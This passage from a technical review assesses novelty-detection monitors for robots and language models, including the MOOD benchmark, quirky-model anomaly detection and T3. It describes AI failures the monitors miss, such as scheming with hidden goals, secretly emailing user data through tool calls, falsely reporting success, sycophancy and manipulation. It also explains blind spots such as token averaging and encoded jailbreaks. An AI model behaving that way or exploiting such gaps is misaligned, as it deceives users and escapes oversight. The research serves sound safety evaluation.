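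RND performed close to chance with OpenVLA and on most of the new tasks. A new task is novel whether or not the robot succeeds, which may explain part of the drop. These results may not hold for other designs, because Park and colleagues applied RND to embeddings of the model's actions, whereas FIPER applies it to embeddings of observations. They also extended the original baselines with examples of failure. They tested FIPER's action entropy separately, with balanced accuracies of about 0.6 to 0.67 in simulation, but did not test FIPER's full combination.

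Hide-and-Seek learns from runs labelled as successes or failures, so it is not a pure novelty detector. Training pushes the highest score in each failed run above the highest score in successful ones. If harmless randomness, such as a brief hesitation, produces the highest score in a successful run, training lowers that score. This directly teaches the monitor which randomness to ignore, but it requires examples of failure, which FAIL-Detect and FIPER were designed to work without.

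Park and colleagues also average the embeddings over short windows. Windows of four steps worked best for OpenVLA and eight for π₀, which executes eight steps before planning again. They set thresholds by conformal calibration on whole successful runs, with target false-alarm rates of 15 to 25%. Even if the calibration guarantee held, an operator might have to accept an interruption in up to a quarter of successful runs. The guarantee may not hold on new tasks, because their scores may not be exchangeable with those from the calibration runs.

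### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

FAIL-Detect and FIPER learn what successful runs look like, but their researchers judge them by the failures they catch. Guérin and colleagues argue that every monitor should be tested this way. They say that a monitor exists to stop wrong outputs, and that testers with labelled data can count those directly, so they don't need to measure novelty as a substitute.

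They also point out that the boundary of novelty is arbitrary. When they brightened ordinary photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. Someone has to decide at which step the photographs become out-of-distribution, but judging whether the classifier's answer is right requires no such cutoff. The best monitor can also differ depending on whether the test counts errors caught or novel images detected. Across 54 combinations of datasets and networks, one of six monitors clearly caught the most errors, but it did not have the highest recall for detecting foreign or altered images.

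Under the error criterion, an alarm about noise, such as the shopping centre's flickering screen, is false if the robot drives past safely and correct if the flicker makes it misjudge its position, however long the screen has been there. Guérin and colleagues also suggest removing examples that the monitored model gets wrong from the monitor's reference data. For one monitor, this raised the average recall of errors from 75% to 77%, with a very small loss of precision.

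One reason to keep novelty detection anyway is the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Its claims apply only to stated operating conditions, and Hodge and colleagues argue that a deployed system has to keep checking whether those conditions still hold. Their example is a car developed for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. Even if the car's network happens to read the sign correctly, nobody has shown that it will read the next one. A novelty alarm at the sign would be false under the error criterion, but the operator would learn from it that the evidence for the car's safety no longer covers its situation.

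In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues combine the two positions. They want testers to judge monitors by wrong predictions, but separately for each likely threat, including new objects, changes in weather and sensor noise. A monitor that catches most errors in fog may miss errors when a camera fails. The response can also depend on the threat, since a backup camera can replace a noisy one but does not help a network recognise an object it has never learned.

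The runway tests by Dario and colleagues support testing each threat separately. On ordinary test images, the novelty detector and the monitor of the network's internal features caught about equally many errors, but the novelty detector wrongly rejected 15.0% of all images and the feature monitor only 6.6%. With artificial noise, the novelty detector caught far more errors:

| Noise level | Images the network got wrong | Errors caught by novelty detector | Errors caught by feature monitor |
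|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 31.9% | Practically all | 12% |
| Heaviest | 81.6% | Practically all | 6% |

The novelty detector caught the network's errors by rejecting almost every image. Its wrong rejections fell from 67.9% of all images at the lightest noise level to 18.4% at the heaviest, because the network was right much less often. Most rejections were therefore false alarms at the lightest level but correct at the heaviest.

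Dario and colleagues accept the high rejection rate because they expect such corrupted images to be rare. That reasoning would not apply to a robot whose camera is noisy every day. Its developers would need to include noisy images in the reference data and test how well the robot works with them, so that the monitor rejects only images noisy enough to cause errors.

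## Novelty detection on language models

A monitor for a language model can score the text of a conversation or the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads the text. Text scores usually rely on perplexity, which is high when the words are improbable given the words before them. Activation scores measure how far the activations are from those produced by reference conversations. Some monitors pass the text to a separate embedding model and score the embedding. Any of these scores can cover the user's prompt, the assistant's response or both, and the choice matters because a harmful response can follow an ordinary prompt.

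Reference data are harder to choose for a language model than for a robot, whose ordinary inputs are whatever its sensors recorded during normal work. Language models train on a large part of the web, and Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, point out that such broad training blurs the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution text. Researchers therefore treat a narrower collection as ordinary, such as conversations judged safe or the requests a particular assistant is meant to handle. An alarm then means only that the text is unlike that collection, and the model may have trained on millions of similar pages.

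### The MOOD benchmark

To test whether a monitor catches new kinds of failure, researchers need failures that its training data lack. This is difficult with commercial guard models, which have trained on very large collections of unsafe conversations. For *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own monitors on deliberately restricted data. The guard-model training set in their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from a public collection, and a language model wrote the responses at requested levels of harm.

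Seven test sets contain failures that the researchers kept out of training. In the jailbreaks, the user disguises a harmful request, for instance by encoding it. In the "missing tools" set, the assistant mishandles function calls, for example by reporting success after an error. In the "hidden tool calls" set, it secretly makes an extra call, such as emailing the user's data to someone. The insecure code set contains code with security holes. The other three sets pair ordinary prompts with unusual responses: scheming, where the assistant's visible reasoning reveals a harmful hidden goal; extreme sycophancy; and "controlling" responses, which subtly push the user towards harm.

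Feng and colleagues set every threshold so that 1% of the 2,160 safe test conversations, or about 22, score above it. They compared five monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters:

- A guard model, fine-tuned on the labelled conversations.
- An ensemble of five guard models, which uses the highest of their scores.
- The guard model plus the perplexity of a language model fine-tuned on the safe conversations.
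- The guard model plus a Mahalanobis distance, from a Gaussian fitted to the guard model's last-layer activations on safe conversations.
- The guard model plus both.

The combined monitors add a multiple of the novelty score to the guard model's score. The researchers chose the largest multiple that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so they needed no examples of the held-out failures. The table gives recall in percent:

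| Test set | Guard | Ensemble | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8 | 90.3 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 28.8 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
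| Sycophancy | 49.9 | 48.2 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 80.4 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Published average | 38.8 | 37.1 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average without familiar unsafe | 31.3 | 29.5 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

The published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, so it overstates how well every monitor catches new failures. Without those conversations, the guard model catches 31.3% of new failures and the best combination catches 39.2%. The improvement is uneven: adding both novelty scores raises recall on jailbreaks by almost 24 percentage points, but every monitor still misses over 90% of the deceptive tool calls and nearly all the insecure code.

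The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model. Feng and colleagues found that the five models' outputs were highly correlated, so the models mostly made the same mistakes.

The size of the improvement also depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, adding both scores raised the published average only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, adding only the Mahalanobis distance raised it from 44.1% to 56.3%, more than adding both scores did. At 1%, the paper's main table and appendix differ by one or two points on the two Mahalanobis combinations, so small differences between the combinations mean little.

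With Qwen2.5, another family of language models, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both novelty scores did slightly better than a guard model about 20 times larger without them, averaging 36.7% against 36.0%. The scores helped the largest Gemma model little, raising its average from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit that model.

A developer could instead train the guard model on more kinds of failure. The researchers trained a Gemma 2 9B guard on six of the seven failure types and tested it on the remaining one. Recall reached 81.6% when the remaining type was scheming, but was still only 1.9% when it was insecure code.

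### How averaging hides a bad tool call

Perplexity helps detect sycophancy because flattery makes many words in the response improbable, but it does not help detect deceptive tool calls, where only a few tokens are unusual. In one example, the user asks the assistant to order a pizza, and the assistant calls a function that calculates mortgage payments. The format of the call and most of the conversation around it are normal.

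Suppose both conversations contain the same total amount of extra surprise, 40 nats, and would otherwise average 2 nats per token:

| Conversation | Unusual tokens | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither failure | None | 2.0 nats | 7.4 |
| Wrong function, 400 tokens | 10, each 4 nats higher | 2.1 nats | 8.2 |
| Flattery, 100 tokens | 80, each 0.5 nats higher | 2.4 nats | 11.0 |

Long function descriptions and repeated formatting dilute the wrong call further. Adding perplexity reduced the guard model's recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%. This suggests that those conversations had fairly low perplexity, perhaps because structured text is repetitive. If so, this is the same error a density model makes when it rates a plain grey image as ordinary.

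Averaging over tokens also weakens activation scores. The Mahalanobis detector in the table uses only the activations at the last token, where the guard model makes its decision. When Feng and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens instead, the combined monitor's average recall fell from 44.8% to 39.3%, barely above the 38.8% of the guard model alone.

Using the last token does not solve the problem of insecure code. One example in the benchmark inserts a web visitor's text directly into a database command, which lets the visitor alter the command. The code otherwise looks ordinary, and the guard model's training did not require it to represent the difference between this code and secure code. Feng and colleagues note that internal representations can lose distinctions that were irrelevant during training.

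### Twenty Swahili conversations

To measure false alarms on text that is unusual but harmless, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. They kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations:

| Monitor | Average recall | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
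| Guard + both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis, with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis combination flagged nearly every Swahili conversation. Adding only 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced the share flagged to 7.6% without lowering average recall. That share is still well above the 1% target.

The covariance matrix explains how so few examples can have such a large effect. Let *n* ordinary conversations have covariance Σ, and suppose that every Swahili conversation shifts the activations by the same amount *δ*, with squared distance *D*² = *δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*. If *m* Swahili examples join the reference data and *m* is much smaller than *n*, the covariance grows by about (*m*/*n*)*δδ*ᵀ. The squared distance caused by the shift becomes

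*D*²/(1 + *mD*²/*n*)

With 50,000 ordinary conversations and an initial *D*² of 10,000, adding 20 examples reduces *D*² to 2,000. The result cannot exceed *n*/*m*, here 2,500, however large *D*² was at first. The added examples raise the detector's estimate of how much activations vary in the Swahili direction, so a new conversation in that direction gets a lower *D*².

This works because Swahili shifts the activations in much the same direction in every conversation. If each of the 20 examples shifted them in a different direction, a new conversation whose shift was at right angles to all of those would keep its squared distance of 10,000. Harmless topics that share a vocabulary or format should behave like Swahili, but a mixture of unrelated, unusual conversations would need many more examples.

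The benchmark contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so the low false-alarm rates don't show that harmful ones would be caught. The guard model may have flagged none of the safe ones because it cannot detect harm in Swahili. The 20 added examples might also cause the Mahalanobis detector to score harmful Swahili conversations as ordinary.

One monitor avoided most of the trade-off. Feng and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned language model how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable, and added its uncertainty to the guard model's score. This combination averaged 41.2% recall and flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. But with the two smaller Qwen models, it did at best slightly better than the guard model alone.

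### Keys, hashes and tables of numbers

A developer's assistant may also receive harmless text that is hard to predict, as access keys are. Examples include tables of measurements and file hashes (strings that identify a file's contents). MOOD has no harmless test set of this kind, and the Swahili figures are a poor guide to such text because a language model can learn Swahili.

A rough calculation shows what a perplexity filter might do. A common type of hash has 64 effectively random characters at 4 bits each, or 256 bits in all. Suppose that the model splits each hash into 40 tokens, and that the rest of the conversation has 300 tokens at 3 bits each:

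| Conversation | Average per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No hash | 3.0 bits | 8 |
| One hash | 3.4 bits | 11 |
| Twenty hashes | 5.5 bits | 44 |

The averaging that hides a bad tool call also keeps one hash from raising the score much. A long list of hashes would probably set off the filter, and adding similar lists to the reference data would not fix this, because each new hash would still add 256 bits of prediction error. Scoring short stretches of text separately would make the bad tool call easier to catch, but a single hash could then cause an alarm.

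An activation score might do better, depending on how the network represents random text. If the activations encode only that the user has pasted a hash, all such conversations shift them in the same direction, and 20 examples in the reference data may be enough to stop the alarms. The alarms will continue if the activations encode the particular characters, because each new hash then shifts them differently. Operators can check which is the case by adding some hashes to the reference data and scoring others.

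Ignoring everything that looks random would also hide some attacks. One jailbreak in MOOD uses ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The encoded message looks much like a random string to a model that has not learned the code. Adding perplexity to the guard model improves jailbreak recall, and prompts like this may explain part of the improvement. Subtracting the model's expected entropy, which stops false alarms about familiar keys, could also hide an encoded request.

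A more targeted solution is to replace each hash with a fixed placeholder before computing perplexity. A simple program can recognise strings of 64 hexadecimal characters, but tables of numbers vary too much for such a rule. The guard model should still receive the original text, because an attacker could encode a request in the same format.

### Quirky models

A model's activations might show that it is answering in an unusual way even when its text looks ordinary. Paul Christiano proposed this idea in 2022 and called it *mechanistic anomaly detection*. To test it, the research group EleutherAI fine-tuned "quirky" language models on question-and-answer datasets. Each model was meant to answer as accurately as it could when the name Alice appeared in a prompt, and to use an unreliable rule when the name was Bob. A detector fitted only to Alice's easy questions had to separate Alice's hard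 questions from Bob's.

The average AUROC on the original test was 0.95, but a detector could succeed just by recognising the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using 16 names for each character. The detector's reference data contained only four of Alice's names, and the test used others. Ordinary test questions therefore differed from the reference data in both name and difficulty. A deployed model's ordinary inputs would often differ from the reference data too.

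They tested two models, Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Most detectors had only the trusted examples, but the last one in the table could also use the unlabelled test data. These are average AUROCs:

| Score computed from activations | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor, which measures isolation from neighbours | 0.846 | 0.762 |
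| Mahalanobis distance after a normalising flow | Not reported | 0.737 |
| Density under the flow | Not reported | 0.581 |
| Number of sparse features never active in the reference data | Not reported | 0.737 |
| Quantum entropy, using unlabelled test data | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Quantum entropy looks for directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones. It can work well when many anomalies share one cause, as Bob's answers do, but it needs a collection of them to work.

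A monitor with an AUROC near 0.8 has low recall when false alarms must be rare. If ordinary and anomalous scores were Gaussian with the same spread, Mistral's AUROC of 0.816 would give a recall of about 15% at a 1% false positive rate, and Llama's 0.741 would give about 8%. An AUROC of 0.936 would still give only 43%.

No detector worked across all models and tasks. For Llama, the detectors' average AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic, depending on the operation, but between 0.42 and 0.53 on other tasks. On questions about city populations, AUROC was 0.909 for Mistral and 0.494 for Llama. In three of the tasks where detection was weak for Llama, the model had not learned the quirky behaviour properly, so there was little to detect. But average detection was also close to chance on population and sentiment questions, where Llama had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently.

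Changing the scoring rule made little difference. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with the count of new sparse features. EleutherAI reports that Mahalanobis scores computed after a normalising flow matched those on raw activations very closely. The flow's own density, however, worked poorly, possibly because fine-tuning or the format of the questions had shifted the activations away from the flow's training data.

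The distance between Alice's and Bob's activations predicted success better. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the two averages by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01. To see why a small shift is hard to detect, suppose the activations have 4,000 independent directions, each with variance 1. An ordinary input's squared distance from the mean averages 4,000, with a standard deviation of about 89. A quirk that shifts one direction by five standard deviations adds only 25 to that average, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate would catch about 2% of the shifted inputs. A detector that used only that direction would catch nearly all of them, but nobody knows the direction in advance.

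Some detectors used estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with the Mahalanobis distance. They sometimes had modest success where detectors based on activations failed, but a simple combination of the two did not improve the results. EleutherAI calls the overall results discouraging and has given further work on the approach a lower priority.

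### Trust the Typical

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses novelty detection without a guard model. Its system, T3, learns only from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags prompts unlike them. The researchers argue that safe prompts occupy a typical set and that attacks tend to fall outside it.

T3 converts each prompt into an embedding with three different models. It draws a neighbourhood around each safe reference prompt, reaching as far as its *k*-th nearest reference neighbour, and another around each new prompt, reaching as far as its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the prompts being tested. For each embedding model, it then computes four numbers:

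1. *Precision* is 1 if the new prompt falls inside any reference prompt's neighbourhood, and 0 otherwise.
2. *Density* measures how many reference neighbourhoods contain the new prompt.
3. *Recall*, in a different sense from the usual one, is the share of reference prompts inside the new prompt's neighbourhood.
4. *Coverage* is 1 if that neighbourhood contains at least one reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.

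Either a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around ordinary data, or a mixture of Gaussians turns the resulting 12 numbers into a novelty score.

Ganguly and colleagues report the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of harmful prompts. The table compares T3's one-class version with two guard models and a commercial toxicity service. The first three rows test abusive language and the others test harmful requests or attacks:

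| Benchmark | T3 | DuoGuard | PolyGuard | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 75.2% | 53.2% | 51.7% |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 61.7% | 22.2% | 10.7% |
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 67.4% | 54.5% | 14.1% |
| AdvBench | 17.3% | 93.3% | 66.5% | 95.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 99.0% | 72.0% | 98.0% |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 95.5% | 64.5% | 95.0% |
| XSTest | 87.6% | 78.1% | 87.1% | 73.8% |

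T3 is impressive on OffensEval, but the paper exaggerates its lead by calling DuoGuard's 75.2% the best competing result. The Perspective API did better than DuoGuard, with 51.7%, and it beat T3 on Civil Comments. To catch 95% of the harmful prompts on HarmBench, T3 would flag more than half of the safe ones, while a version of the guard model Llama Guard would flag 36.0%. A harmful request may look much like a harmless one, whereas abusive messages differ from ordinary requests in vocabulary and tone.

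The safe examples in these tests come from the researchers' own held-out prompts, so T3 may partly be recognising the source of a prompt. This matters most for its results in other languages. After training only on safe English text, T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on toxic prompts in each of 14 languages. A detector that flagged everything not in English would also do very well on the other 13. The Swahili test in MOOD shows that this is a practical concern, and T3 needs a similar test with safe prompts in each language. The same concern applies to its false positive rates of about 1% or less on policy violations involving code and human resources, because the ordinary prompts were general.

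Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on OR-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often models refuse safe prompts that look risky. The version with Gaussians had a false positive rate of 22.2% and the one-class version had 25.2%, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard and 43.5% for DuoGuard.

They also tested overlapping safe and harmful text, using human preference data with preferred responses as safe and rejected ones as harmful. The preferred responses already contained profanity and differed only slightly from the rejected ones. Every method had an AUROC of about 0.5. By contrast, T3 reached 0.98, with a false positive rate of 4.4%, on jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests as a student's questions. The researchers conclude that the method depends on carefully chosen reference data.

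A prompt's score can also depend on the other new prompts in the test batch, which determine the size of its neighbourhood. Thousands of similar abusive messages would have small neighbourhoods containing few safe prompts. A single abusive message among varied traffic might have a much larger neighbourhood and look more ordinary. An operator would need to test T3 on realistic mixtures of prompts, not only on batches from one benchmark.

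### Transitions between sparse features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable topics, such as company earnings. Shaheen and Mendelson use the features to check whether a request falls within a specialised assistant's domain. They score how the active features change from one layer of the language model to the next, using only in-domain examples as reference data.

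For each text, the method averages the feature values over all tokens, removes features that are common in text generally, and keeps the ten strongest at each layer. It then counts how often feature *i* at one layer occurs with feature *j* at the next, and turns the counts into probabilities *p*(*j* | *i*). The novelty score is the average surprisal, −log *p*(*j* | *i*), over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers.

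The researchers compared this score with a likelihood ratio between a language model and a copy fine-tuned on in-domain text. The table gives false positive rates at 95% recall for Gemma 2 2B:

| Reference data and foreign text | Feature transitions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, short film-review sentences | 11.0% | 0.3% |
| Newsgroup posts, full film reviews | 62.4% | 0.7% |
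| News on one topic, news on others (average of four) | 36% | 73% |
| Five kinds of request to an assistant, two others | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Requests of 150 kinds, requests outside them | 83.3% | 56.1% |

The likelihood ratio did far better than feature transitions when the foreign text came from a different source, but feature transitions did better when only the news topic changed. Staff can also look up the features behind a feature-transition score. For example, when business news was the reference data, an article labelled as technology scored as ordinary because it reported Intel's profits, so the score was arguably correct.

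The sparse features were important to this result. A related detector had an average false positive rate on the news topics of 38.4% with sparse features and 63.8% with raw activations. More complex models of the sequence of layers did not improve on simple transition counts.

Variety in the reference data can still raise transition scores. If a feature always leads to the same ten features in the next layer, each has a probability of 1/10 and the average score is log 10, or 2.3 nats. If it leads to ten drawn evenly from 1,000, the average score is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however many examples the detector has counted. An ordinary request from a varied domain can therefore score higher than a request from outside the reference domains whose feature transitions are common in the reference data.

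This may contribute to the poor result on the 150 kinds of request, which range from banking to mechanical instructions. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the result mainly to features that are too coarse to distinguish such specific requests, so that many kinds share the same features and lead to varied, overlapping transitions. Using the larger Gemma 2 9B reduced the false positive rate from 83.3% to 48.3%, better than the likelihood ratio's 64.4% with the same model. However, the detector would still reject almost half of the requests the assistant was meant to handle.
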